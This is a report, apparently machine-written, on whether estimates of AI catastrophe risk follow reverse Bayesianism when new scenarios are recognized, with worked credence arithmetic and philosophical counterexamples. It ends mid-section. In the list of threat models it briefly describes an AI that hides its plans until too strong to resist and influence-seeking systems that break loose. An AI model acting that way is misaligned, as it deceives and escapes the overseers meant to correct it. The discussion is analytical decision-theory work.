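# Testing whether AI risk estimates follow reverse Bayesianism when new scenarios are recognized

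## The rule and the question put to it

Reverse Bayesianism is a rule about how a person's beliefs change when she thinks of a possibility she had never considered. She takes probability for the new possibility from all the old ones, in proportion to how probable she thought each was, so if she held one old possibility to be twice as probable as another, she still does afterwards. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced the rule to economics in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), and philosophers have argued about it since.

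People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often state them as probabilities, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction this century or the chance of a catastrophe by one particular route. Meanwhile, other writers have described routes that few people had discussed. A researcher who gave estimates in 2018 and again in 2025 may have had more dangers in mind the second time. If so, comparing her two sets of estimates gives some information about how she adjusted her probabilities to make room for the new dangers.

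### Learning, and considering something new

A credence is a person's degree of belief in something, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Credences are easiest to handle on a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one will turn out true. The credences on a partition add up to 1.

Bayesian updating, which philosophers also call conditionalisation, is the standard account of how credences should respond to evidence. Suppose a friend draws a marble from an urn and hides it in her fist. An onlooker gives 40% credence to black, 40% to white and 20% to green. The friend peeks and truthfully says that the marble is not green. The onlooker's credence in green drops to zero, and her credences in black and white rise to 50% each. In general, the new credence in B after learning A is the old credence in "A and B" divided by the old credence in A. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson,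 in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call this rule conservative because it keeps fixed whatever the evidence does not directly bear on. The friend's remark had no bearing on whether the marble was black or white, so the two colours remain equally likely.

That procedure works only on credences the woman already has. It requires dividing by her old credence in A, which must be above zero. If A never crossed her mind, she has no credence to divide by. Updating can therefore shift probability among the possibilities she has considered or rule some out, but it cannot add a new one. Karni and Vierø, in the working paper that preceded their article, describe the Bayesian's universe as one that shrinks with each discovery, whereas in ordinary experience the universe grows. One of their examples is Columbus, who before sailing could consider reaching India, turning back, losing some of his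 ships or ending up at the bottom of the ocean. He could not consider finding an unknown continent, so Bayesian updating at sea could not have given that possibility any probability.

Awareness growth happens when a person comes to consider a possibility she had not considered before, as Columbus did. It differs from learning, which tells her something about which of the possibilities she already considers is true. Philosophers discussed the difficulty earlier as "the problem of new theories", which Clark Glymour raised in 1980 and John Earman took up in 1992. They asked how a scientist should revise her confidence in the existing theories when somebody proposes one that nobody had thought of. Richard Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022), writes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how credences should respond to evidence but no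 satisfactory one for awareness growth.

Awareness can grow by expansion or by refinement, and Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a trip to the cinema. Someone who expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy expands her awareness when she realizes that it could be a drama, which neither possibility covered. She refines her awareness when she realizes that the film's foreign dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, which splits each existing possibility into an easy version and a hard one.

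The two are harder to tell apart when a list has an entry for "something else", as lists of AI dangers often do. On a list that runs "thriller, comedy, something else", the last entry already covers drama, so thinking of drama only splits that entry. Several philosophers build their accounts of awareness growth around such an entry, which they call a catch-all. For AI risk the useful term is the residual, meaning the entry for AI catastrophes that no named scenario describes. A forecaster needs a residual to be able to make room for a new danger without changing the rest of her list.

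### What the rule requires

Suppose the woman with the urn now believes its marbles are half black and half white, so she gives each colour 50%. Then she finds out that somebody has added red marbles, a colour she had not considered. Her probabilities already add up to 1, so she must lower at least one of them to make room for red. Under reverse Bayesianism, black and white remain equally probable. If she gives red 20%, black and white go to 40% each; if she gives red 50%, they go to 25% each. Moving to 30% black, 50% white and 20% red would break the rule, because red's whole share would come out of black.

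Going from 50 and 50 to 40, 40 and 20 reverses the earlier exercise with the green marble, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism. Karni and Vierø make the same observation. In Bayesian updating, when a possibility is ruled out, its probability is divided among the remaining possibilities in proportion to the probabilities they already had. When a new possibility is added, the existing ones give up probability in proportion too. In their words, the "likelihood ratios of events in the original state space remain intact".

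Karni and Vierø derive this from assumptions about choice. The main one for expansions is that if two bets pay the same when the newly discovered thing happens and differ only on the old possibilities, a person ranks them the same way before and after the discovery. In the urn example, the woman was indifferent between winning a prize on black and winning the same prize on white. Neither bet pays on red, so under this assumption she is still indifferent once red marbles appear, and she must still hold black and white to be equally probable. Applied to every such pair of bets, the assumption fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two old possibilities. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) credits the result to a 2012 paper by Hayashi as well as to Karni and Vierø's article.

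The derivation does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø admit that this may look like a serious limitation, but they reply that ordinary Bayesian theory also doesn't settle where a person's starting credences come from. Whether a forecaster gives a new danger 1% or 30% is therefore no evidence for or against reverse Bayesianism. The relevant evidence is whether the ratios among her probabilities for the dangers she already recognized stayed the same.

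A person who departs from the rule has not necessarily made a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality does not always require following it, because a new possibility can itself be a reason to favour one old possibility over another. In a preliminary note of October 2025, Burkhard Schipper shows that someone who is very slightly unsure of her starting credences may not look like a reverse Bayesian when her awareness grows, even though she applies the rule to each set of credences she thinks she might hold. The test therefore examines how people's estimates changed, and whether they should have changed that way is a separate question.

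There is also a measurement problem, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) treats formally. The credences a researcher collects after a person's awareness grows may also reflect ordinary learning, even if that person follows the rule perfectly. In the urn example, the woman came to consider red marbles and learned at the same moment that the urn contained some. A paper that names a new AI danger usually has the same two effects on readers, because it both describes the danger and presents arguments for it.

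### Scenarios and their dates

In writing on AI risk, a scenario is a described route by which AI could cause a catastrophe. It typically covers who or what does the damage, by which steps, and why nobody stops it in time. Many researchers use the term "threat model" for the same thing. Four influential ones, with the dates at which they got their best-known statements:

- **2014, sudden takeover.** In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI hides its plans until it is too strong for anyone to resist.
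- **March 2019, "What failure looks like".** Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes humans slowly losing their grip to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and influence-seeking systems that eventually break loose.
- **January 2025, gradual disempowerment.** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any coordinated grab for power.
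- **April 2025, AI-enabled coups.** Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) covers a small group, or one person, who uses advanced AI to seize control of a country.

These dates do not mark the moments at which everybody's awareness grew. Christiano says in *What failure looks like* that none of its concerns are novel. Kulveit and colleagues list a page of forerunners to their idea, including Bostrom's 2002 discussion of futures in which evolution erodes human values, a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on a gradual handover of control under competitive pressure, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2024 "accumulative" account of AI risk. Forethought presents the coup scenario as "a new and serious threat", but in *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing the report on the forum LessWrong, its author says that coups and AI takeover have "pretty similar threat models".

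The dates are better read as the points by which a scenario had a name and a standard text to cite. A specialist may have thought of the scenario years earlier. If so, publication did not make her aware of anything new, and reverse Bayesianism does not apply to any change she made to her estimates that month, though she may well have learned something from the arguments. A member of the public who read about the scenario for the first time is a much clearer test case, but she is less likely to have written down an estimate beforehand.

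The coup scenario is also hard to classify because a forecaster with an entry for "AI takeover" may have meant only a takeover by the AI systems themselves, or any seizure of power in which AI was decisive. If she meant the first, coups are an expansion of her list. Otherwise they are a refinement, and her takeover entry should split in two.

### Where did the probability come from?

Any credence given to a new scenario has to come from the possibilities already on the list. The question is which of them lost probability when scenarios like these four were recognized. Part of the answer is whether and how total AI risk changed. Total AI risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe by any route, named or not, and it is what most published estimates give.

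If forecasters followed reverse Bayesianism, they shrank all their older estimates by the same factor. Alternatively, they may have kept their older risk estimates and added the new danger to them, so that total AI risk rose by the full amount and only the probability of "no AI catastrophe" fell. They may instead have lowered their estimates for particular older scenarios. Christiano's post could have had this effect, because it opens by describing a malicious AI that surprises its creators and says that failure will probably not look like that. A reader who was persuaded would have lowered her estimate for sudden takeover in particular. Finally, the new scenario's probability may have come from the residual. A forecaster who had set aside 5% for dangers that nobody had yet described could move some of it to the new scenario and change nothing else.

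A forecaster who said 10% both before and after a new scenario appeared may have drawn on her residual, cut her estimate for sudden takeover, or ignored the new scenario. A single overall number often can't distinguish these possibilities. Checking the ratios requires estimates for each scenario from both before and after.

Some public statements hint at an answer. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 put "an additional 50% chance" on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. The word "additional" suggests that he counted this on top of other routes to catastrophe. But the remark doesn't include his estimates for those other routes from before he took the gradual one seriously, so it cannot show which of them, if any, he revised.

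Readers of the *AI-enabled coups* post debated a similar question. One commenter assumed that a human takeover takes probability equally from an AI takeover and from no takeover. Another disagreed, arguing that a leader who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the systems with enormous power. If they hand that power back to him, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the probability of a human takeover comes disproportionately from futures with no takeover. Both commenters already had the coup scenario in mind, so they were disagreeing about how known possibilities relate, and neither was reporting a change of mind on first hearing of one. Still, the exchange shows that treating the existing possibilities equally is a substantive assumption that thoughtful people can have reasons to reject.

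*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan, Proto and colleagues, 2025) tested reverse Bayesianism in the laboratory and found no systematic departure from it when the changed world still contained elements of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually discarded their old model and adopted a completely different one. It is hard to say which condition is closer to AI forecasting, because a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* may add a scenario to her list of risks or decide that she had misunderstood the whole problem.

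Nobody appears to have directly tested whether AI risk estimates follow reverse Bayesianism. Two web searches and two preprint searches found no published study that does so, but this is thin evidence, and relevant work may exist under another name. The closest work found is an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on how worry about AI should change over time. He applies ordinary Bayesian norms, under which a person can sometimes expect, within limits, to grow more worried before growing less so. He also warns against consistency for its own sake: someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops". His advice covers how worried to be as AI progresses, but not how to divide the 10% between the scenarios that person knew last year and those they have heard of since.

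## What each explanation predicts, in numbers

Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to a takeover by AI systems, 2% to a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI, 5% to other AI catastrophes that she cannot name, and 85% to no AI catastrophe. Her total AI risk is 15%. Then she reads about a scenario she had never considered and gives it 4%. Those 4 points have to come out of her other probabilities, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of reductions.

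The forecaster and her numbers are hypothetical. The calculations are original to this report, since none of the authors cited below applied their formulas to AI risk, but they need little more than arithmetic.

### The rule as a formula

Let P₀ stand for her credences before she considered the new scenario and P₁ for her credences afterwards. Reverse Bayesianism requires that, for any two old possibilities A and B that both had credences above zero,

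P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B)

She thought takeover four times as probable as misuse, and under the rule she must keep that ratio. The rule also covers "no AI catastrophe", which she must still think 17 times as probable as "other".

Once she has chosen a credence q for the new scenario, the formula determines her other credences. To keep every ratio the same, she must multiply every old credence by one common factor. The old credences added up to 1, so the scaled ones add up to that factor. Adding q has to bring the sum back to 1, so the factor is 1 − q. Here q is 4%, so she multiplies each old credence by 0.96. Takeover falls to 7.68%, misuse to 1.92%, "other" to 4.8% and "no AI catastrophe" to 81.6%. "No AI catastrophe" loses 3.4 points, far more than any other entry, because it was the largest to begin with.

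Now let T stand for her old total AI risk. After the change her old catastrophe entries add up to T(1 − q), and the new scenario contributes q, so the new total is

T(1 − q) + q = T + q(1 − T)

With T at 15% and q at 4%, this comes to 18.4%.

Steele and Stefánsson quote an equivalent version of the rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley that allows a quick check. The new credences, given that one of the old possibilities is true, should equal the old credences. In the example, this means removing the new scenario and dividing each remaining credence by 0.96. If the results match the old credences exactly, the forecaster followed the rule.

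None of this restricts q. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, treat this as a gap and propose an extra assumption that narrows the range of revised probabilities. Statisticians have long had rules that fix the chance of something new. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* discusses what is probably the oldest, which Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. After nine draws from an urn with unknown contents, his rule gives a one in ten chance that the tenth draw will be of a new kind. When a new kind does turn up, the rule also keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the kinds already seen. An AI forecaster has no draws to count, because none of the catastrophes on her list has happened, so anyone testing reverse Bayesianism on her estimates has to use the q she gives.

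### If an old entry already covered the scenario

The 18.4% figure assumes an expansion, meaning that none of the forecaster's old entries covered the new scenario. Suppose instead that she had always used "AI catastrophe" to mean a catastrophe by any route, including ones she hadn't heard of. Recognizing the new scenario is then a refinement. "AI catastrophe" and "no AI catastrophe" were both old possibilities, so their ratio must stay at 15 to 85. Together they still cover every possible future, so they must add up to 100%. Total AI risk therefore stays at 15%, whatever credence she gives the new scenario.

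*Unforeseen Evidence* gives the general version of this argument. In a refinement, the set of all possibilities stays the same and has probability 1 before and after. Substituting this set for B in the formula gives P₁(A) = P₀(A), so every old possibility keeps its probability. In an expansion, the set grows, and only the credences conditional on the old possibilities stay the same.

The same rule applied to the same numbers gives 18.4% in one case and 15% in the other because "no AI catastrophe" means something different in each. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to "basic propositions", which contain no "not". They point out that if the rule applied to both A and not-A, a person's old credences could never change, which would leave no room for an expansion. So in the expansion case, the 85% entry has to mean the catastrophe-free futures that the forecaster had already pictured. If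 it meant "anything other than takeover, misuse and the rest", it would already include the new scenario.

Karni and Vierø distinguish the discovery of a new consequence from the discovery of a new act, and a real AI scenario could involve either. In their model, a new consequence adds possibilities to the list, while a new act splits the existing ones. Syphilis is one of their examples of a new consequence, since Europeans had not known of the disease before the voyages to America. The nuclear chain reaction is an example of a new act, since people already knew about explosions and physicists found a new way to produce them.

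Most AI scenarios look more like the chain reaction, because human extinction was a familiar idea long before anyone described a particular way for AI to cause it. The analogy is loose, since a scenario isn't an act the forecaster could choose, but it suggests treating a new scenario as a refinement if her estimate covered extinction by any route. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify. She may never have pictured a future in which people live on without any influence over their societies, and in that case it is a new outcome, as syphilis was.

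Karni and Vierø also consider a case that isn't strictly awareness growth. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew of both the disease and the bowls, but didn't think the bowls could contribute to the disease. When someone comes to see such a link as possible after thinking it impossible, the model again requires her to shrink all her other credences in proportion. So if a forecaster's old records give a scenario 0% and she now gives it 4%, the model requires the same adjustment as if she had never heard of it before.

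### The residual

The 5% for "other" complicates the example because it already covers whatever she has yet to recognize, as "something else" does on the list of films. Strictly speaking, then, no AI scenario can be an expansion for her.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that all awareness growth works this way, because on the standard Bayesian picture the set of all possibilities never changes and must always have had room for "something else". On this view, the forecaster would take the 4% out of "other", leaving 1% there, and change nothing else.

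The usual objection is that nobody can say how probable "something else" is, because its contents are by definition unknown. The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn propose giving the entry either an indefinite credence or none at all. De Canson, replying to them, thinks the objection is not a reason to abandon the standard picture. It is still a practical worry for a test on real forecasters, because a forecaster may write 5% next to "other" mainly to make her list add up to 100%, and may not think to draw on that number when a new scenario comes along.

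In Karni and Vierø's earlier model, people act as though their list of consequences is complete, no matter how often it has turned out not to be. In their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014 working paper, 2017 journal article), a person knows that she may be missing something, and the list includes a residual entry that means "none of the above".

Their illustration has two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail, or do something unforeseen. Of the nine possible combinations, four involve only success and failure, and five include at least one unforeseen effect. If doctors then discover a side effect that nobody had imagined, the first four combinations stay as they were. The other five split, because "something unforeseen" now divides into the new side effect and whatever remains unforeseen.

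In the model, the four described combinations keep their ratios to one another. So do the five that involved something unforeseen, if each is counted together with the pieces it has split into. But the model does not fix the ratio between a described combination and one that involved something unforeseen, so a discovery can change how much a person thinks she is missing. Karni and Vierø allow this amount to increase or decrease. Mapping a region of the Earth left explorers with fewer regions to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA solved some problems but opened up so many others that scientists' ignorance seemed larger than before.

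For the forecaster, the described entries are takeover, misuse and "no AI catastrophe", at 8, 2 and 85. These must keep their ratios. "Other" is free. Write r₀ for its old credence and r₁ for its new one. The described entries added up to 1 − r₀ before and must add up to 1 − q − r₁ now, so she multiplies each by (1 − q − r₁) / (1 − r₀). The total then depends on how she feels about what she is still missing:

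- If she thinks she has now found most of what was missing and cuts "other" from 5% to 1%, the factor is exactly 1. Takeover, misuse and "no AI catastrophe" don't move, and total AI risk stays at 15%.
- If she keeps "other" at 5%, the factor is about 0.958 and the total rises to 18.6%.
- If the discovery makes her wonder what else she has overlooked and she raises "other" to 8%, the factor is about 0.926 and the total rises to 21.3%.

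In all three cases takeover remains four times as probable as misuse, so all three satisfy the later model, which restricts only the ratios between the described entries. De Canson's view is stricter, requiring that the new scenario and what is left of "other" together keep the old 5%. Only the 1% case meets this requirement, because it is the residual draw, in which the new scenario's probability comes entirely out of "other".

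This flexibility makes the later model harder to refute. If the new scenario is given 4%, the model permits any total from about 14.1% to nearly 100%. The total is lowest if the forecaster decides that nothing remains to be discovered. A change in total AI risk alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether she followed the model.

### Five explanations and their signatures

Five accounts could explain where the 4 points came from. *Proportional rescaling* shrinks every old entry, including "other", by the same factor, as reverse Bayesianism requires for an expansion. *Addition* takes all 4 points from "no AI catastrophe", a *residual draw* takes them from "other", and *displacement* takes them from one or a few older named scenarios, here takeover alone. *Rescaling within AI catastrophe* keeps total AI risk at 15% and shrinks the old catastrophe entries by a common factor, here 11/15.

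| Credence (%) | Before | Proportional rescaling | Addition | Residual draw | Displacement | Rescaling within AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 8 | 7.68 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 5.87 |
| Misuse | 2 | 1.92 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Other | 5 | 4.80 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 |
| New scenario | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No AI catastrophe | 85 | 81.6 | 81 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| **Total AI risk** | **15** | **18.4** | **19** | **15** | **15** | **15** |

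These columns are hard to compare by eye, because a change of half a point means little for an entry at 85% and a lot for one at 2%. It is easier to compare changes in the natural logarithm of each old entry's ratio to "no AI catastrophe". Zero means the ratio stayed the same, a positive number means the danger became more probable relative to "no AI catastrophe", and a negative number means it became less so. A small figure is close to the percentage change in the ratio, so +0.05 is a rise of about 5%. Subtracting one entry's figure from another's gives the change in the log of the ratio between those two, so the three figures in a column give the change in every ratio in the old list.

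| Change in log ratio to "no AI catastrophe" | Proportional rescaling | Addition | Residual draw | Displacement | Rescaling within AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0 | +0.048 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.310 |
| Misuse | 0 | +0.048 | 0 | 0 | −0.310 |
| Other | 0 | +0.048 | −1.609 | 0 | −0.310 |

Proportional rescaling gives zeros throughout its column. Addition raises all the old dangers by the same small amount, and rescaling within AI catastrophe lowers them all by the same, larger amount. A residual draw produces one large drop, in "other", and displacement produces a drop in whichever named scenario lost probability to the new one.

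Halving takeover or cutting "other" to a fifth of its size would stand out in almost any record, but the +0.048 shift under addition would not. If the forecaster raised misuse from 2% to 3% for an unrelated reason, that entry would move by about 0.4, more than eight times as far. Rounding to whole percentages also hides the difference between addition and proportional rescaling in the smaller entries, because 7.68%, 1.92% and 4.8% round to the original 8%, 2% and 5%.

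Sometimes the size of q rules out an explanation without any comparison of ratios. A new scenario cannot draw more from the residual than the residual held. An "other" category at 5% could supply one new scenario at 4% but not a second of the same size. If the forecaster gives a new scenario 10%, at least half of that came from elsewhere. If the total stays at 15%, a new scenario cannot get 20%.

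Forecasters may also mix the patterns. Someone who takes 2 points from "other" and 2 from "no AI catastrophe" ends up with a total of 17%. Her figures for takeover and misuse rise by about 0.024 each, and "other" falls by about 0.49. A record with three or more old entries may be enough to estimate how much each pattern contributed.

The same numbers can follow or break the rule depending on what the old entries meant. Suppose the new scenario is an AI-enabled coup, and the forecaster splits her 8% for takeover into 4% for coups and 4% for takeover by the AI systems. If her old entry included coups, she has followed the rule, which requires only that the two parts add up to 8%. If it excluded them, the same split is displacement, which breaks the rule.

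The addition pattern can also be read in two ways. A forecaster may have counted a future of comfortable but powerless people under "no AI catastrophe" and then, after reading *Gradual Disempowerment*, decided that it should count as a catastrophe. In that case, the scenario came out of the 85% entry because she had already counted it there, and the new total of 19% reflects a change in what she calls a catastrophe. Reclassification could also produce rescaling within AI catastrophe if the new category cuts across all the old ones, as the difficulty of the dialogue cuts across film genres. For example, "catastrophes that unfold over decades" might take the same fraction of takeover, misuse and "other".

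The signature therefore shows where the probability came from, but deciding whether the forecaster broke the rule takes separate evidence about what her old entries covered. With that evidence, an analyst can add the new scenario back to the entry that used to contain it and then compute the ratios. If the 4% for coups is added back to takeover, the takeover entry returns to 8% and its figure returns to zero.

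### Why total AI risk alone is a weak test

In the example, a total that stays at 15% is evidence against both proportional rescaling and addition but is consistent with the other three explanations. A rise of 3 or 4 points suggests proportional rescaling or addition, which are harder to tell apart.

Addition gives a new total of T + q, and proportional rescaling gives T + q(1 − T). The difference is q × T, which in the example is 0.04 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points. The two explanations disagree only about whether the old catastrophe entries shrink, so their predictions are close when those entries are small. A forecaster with a total of 2% who recognizes a scenario at 1% would reach 2.98% under proportional rescaling and 3% under addition, and no survey could tell these apart. A forecaster with a total of 60% who recognizes a scenario at 10% would reach 64% under proportional rescaling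 and 70% under addition, a visible gap. People who already thought the risk was high are therefore much more informative for this comparison than people who thought it was low.

Recognizing several scenarios one after another also widens the gap between rescaling and addition. Karni and Vierø note that their rule can apply repeatedly, once for each discovery. If the forecaster recognizes four new scenarios in turn and gives each 4% at the time, proportional rescaling multiplies her probability of "no AI catastrophe" by 0.96 four times, lowering it from 85% to about 72.2%. Her total risk estimate is then about 27.8%, against 31% under addition. But four discoveries may take years, and she will have learned much else about AI in the meantime.

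A total that exactly matches an explanation's prediction is still weak evidence for that explanation. Suppose she takes 3.4 points from "no AI catastrophe" and 0.6 from takeover. Her total becomes 18.4%, as proportional rescaling predicts. But takeover has fallen from four times as probable as misuse to 3.7 times. She has therefore not followed reverse Bayesianism, though someone who saw only the total would conclude that she had.

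### Why shares given a catastrophe are not enough

A survey may instead ask how likely each of these scenarios is to be the cause if an AI catastrophe happens. The answers are shares that add up to 100%, and they look promising because they cover each scenario separately. The forecaster's old shares would be 53.3% for takeover, 13.3% for misuse and 33.3% for "other".

Suppose that a second survey adds the new scenario to the list and she answers 40% for takeover, 10% for misuse, 25% for "other" and 25% for the new scenario. Takeover is still four times as probable as misuse and 1.6 times as probable as "other", as before. It is tempting to conclude that she followed reverse Bayesianism. But three of the five explanations produce exactly these answers:

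| Explanation | Credence in the new scenario | New total AI risk | Shares she reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling within AI catastrophe | 3.75% | 15% | 40, 10, 25, 25 |
| Proportional rescaling | 4.76% | 19.05% | 40, 10, 25, 25 |
| Addition | 5% | 20% | 40, 10, 25, 25 |

A question that begins by supposing a catastrophe can't distinguish the three explanations. They differ in how the old catastrophe entries change relative to "no AI catastrophe", and the question leaves that entry out. All three keep the old dangers in the ratio 8 to 2 to 5. Her share for the new scenario doesn't help either, because each explanation leaves q open and some value of q will produce any share she might report.

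Shares can still reveal the other patterns. If she had made room for the new scenario by a residual draw, she would have reported 53.3% for takeover, 13.3% for misuse, 8.3% for "other" and 25% for the new scenario. If she had displaced takeover instead, she would have reported 28.3% for takeover, 13.3% for misuse, 33.3% for "other" and 25% for the new scenario. Only the displacement would count against Karni and Vierø's later model, because "other" can change freely in that model. Testing the model on shares requires at least two named scenarios that appeared in both survey rounds, so that the ratios between them can be compared.

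Asking about total AI risk in both rounds would help a good deal. If her total stayed at 15% while her shares kept their old ratios, she rescaled within AI catastrophe. If her total rose to about 20%, she did not, but the predictions of proportional rescaling and addition would still differ by less than a percentage point.

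## When the old ratios should change

Suppose the forecaster who gave 8% to takeover and 2% to misuse reads about a new scenario and changes her estimates to 7.6% and 3.4%. She used to think takeover four times as probable as misuse, and now she thinks it about 2.2 times as probable, so she has not followed reverse Bayesianism. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether she should have followed it.

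### The case for keeping the ratios

Karni and Vierø argue that the woman with the urn, who was indifferent between betting on black and betting on white for the same prize, has no reason to start preferring one bet when red marbles appear. Chakravarty and colleagues call the assumptions behind this argument consistency axioms and treat them as the key to the model.

Richard Bradley reaches a version of the same rule without appealing to bets. When a person conditionalises, she becomes certain of what she has learned and keeps her credences conditional on it unchanged. Bradley extends the second requirement to awareness growth, including refinements. Suppose someone gave 20% to cold and cloudy weather and then realizes that the day could be humid or dry. In his view, she should divide the 20% between the humid and dry versions, because learning that her list of possibilities was too coarse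 gives her no reason to change her credences in the possibilities on it.

Keeping the old ratios has some appeal for AI risk. A forecaster who reads a description of a new danger, without any argument, does not seem to learn anything about whether takeover is more likely than misuse.

But both arguments assume that the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Suppose someone who expects either rain or snow tomorrow realizes that it might be misty. If this reminds her that the town is on the coast, where snow is rare, she has a reason to raise the probability of rain relative to snow. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in the models its supporters use, where each new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones, but they think it fails outside those models.

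### How a new possibility can be a reason

Their counterexample for refinements again uses the filmgoer who expects a thriller or a comedy. She now realizes that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects him to have picked a film with easy dialogue, which she associates with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller, although nobody has told her anything about it.

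Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers, but suppose she began with 50% on each genre. She now thinks it 80% likely that the dialogue is easy, and she gives a thriller 70% if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Her credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, but reverse Bayesianism requires it to stay at 50%.

A defender of the rule could say that she has only corrected careless reasoning, since she knew about the owner all along and should have favoured a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that until she thought of the difficulty of the language, nothing connected what she knew about the owner with the genre of the film.

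Another defence of reverse Bayesianism splits the change into two stages. First the filmgoer's awareness grows and the ratios stay fixed, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because she only thinks of a distinction and nothing further happens to her at the second stage.

One could also argue that "the film is a thriller" expresses a different proposition once she has language in mind, so there is no old ratio to preserve. This saves the rule but makes it empty, because no record of anyone's estimates could ever violate it.

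Expansions can have the same effect. A man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not crossed his mind. The party would explain what he saw, so without seeing anything new, he now thinks an affair less probable relative to the two being warm friends. A forecaster who has read some AI behaviour as a sign of coming takeover could be in the same position when a new scenario accounts for that behaviour.

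### Two stories with the same starting credences

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a different problem. In her first story, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives 50% to the landlord and 50% to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, she also gives 50% to "a tenant". Then she realizes there might be another tenant. It seems natural to take probability equally from the landlord and Bob, ending with, say, 40% on each and 20% on the other tenant. This raises the probability of "a tenant" from 50% to 60%.

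In the second story, someone gives a fair ten-pence coin a 50% chance of heads and a 50% chance of tails, and she believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads must stay at 50%, so Stonehenge's probability must come entirely from the lion's.

The two stories start with the same credences, but the landlord and Bob should keep their ratio while heads and the lion should not. A rule that uses only the old credences cannot give both answers. Reverse Bayesianism in its general form gives neither, because it requires "Bob" and "a tenant" to keep the equal credences they started with, which leaves no credence for the other tenant.

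Steele and Stefánsson had proposed, in a manuscript, applying the rule only to pairs of possibilities for which the discovery is evidentially irrelevant. By their definition, a pair qualifies if both members are incompatible with the new possibility. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so their probabilities would have to stay equal. If Stonehenge got 20%, heads and the lion would get 40% each, and a coin known to be fair would have a 60% chance of landing tails.

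Mahtani thinks the missing factor is an attitude the guest already had. A first-time visitor to a flat that looks like communal housing is mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, while an old friend who knows the flat well is astonished. The guest had not thought of another tenant in either case, so her conscious credences cannot explain the difference. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws another lesson from the same stories. He argues that philosophers need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before they can state a rule, such as reverse Bayesianism, for extending her credences over the new set.

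### When a person abandons her old credences

Pettigrew gives a counterexample that involves no hidden evidence. Someone knows nothing about her friend Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. She might reasonably assign a quarter to each of the four positions, because she would have done so had she known of all four from the start. The probability of "liberal" then rises from a third to a half, and its ratio to the probability of "conservative" rises from 1 to 2. Pettigrew says that the same cases count against Bradley's version of the rule.

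This is the most worrying of the counterexamples for anyone who wants to test forecasters. Psychologists call it the unpacking effect when people judge an event more probable because its parts are listed by name, and they usually treat it as a bias. A forecaster who spreads her credence evenly over the listed scenarios would show the same pattern. Splitting takeover into three named kinds would raise her total for takeover, and a tester could not tell from her estimates alone whether she was following Pettigrew's reasoning or was swayed by the length of the list. His reasoning also suits a person with no information about the options, which poorly describes someone who has spent years thinking about AI risk.

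Pettigrew then asks whether six of the standard arguments for conditionalisation can be extended to awareness growth. All six support the same rule for learning from evidence, but they have different implications when awareness grows. Some place no constraint on the new credences. Others require only that a person's old credences be an average of the ones she might end up with, which is too weak to rule out bizarre revisions. The strongest require her to keep her credences in the old possibilities when her awareness grows by refinement, but they give no guidance for expansions.

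That last result holds only while the person still judges by her old credences. Pettigrew thinks awareness growth often stops her from doing so, for example when she realizes that she would have set different credences if she had considered the new possibility from the start. He recognizes no norm about when this should happen. The effect is usually limited to related credences, though. Discovering that Jan could be a leftist may unsettle a person's credences about Jan's politics, but it gives her no reason to revise her estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

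### Separating awareness from evidence

The two-stage defence that Steele and Stefánsson reject gets a more careful treatment from Evan Piermont in *Unforeseen Evidence*. His rule, extended Bayesianism, allows for a person who becomes aware of something and receives evidence about it at once. Her new credences satisfy the rule if she could have reached them in two steps:

1. She extends her old credences to cover the new distinctions and leaves every old entry at its old value.
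2. She conditions on the evidence in the ordinary way.

She need not actually go through the steps, and nobody needs to observe the credences in between.

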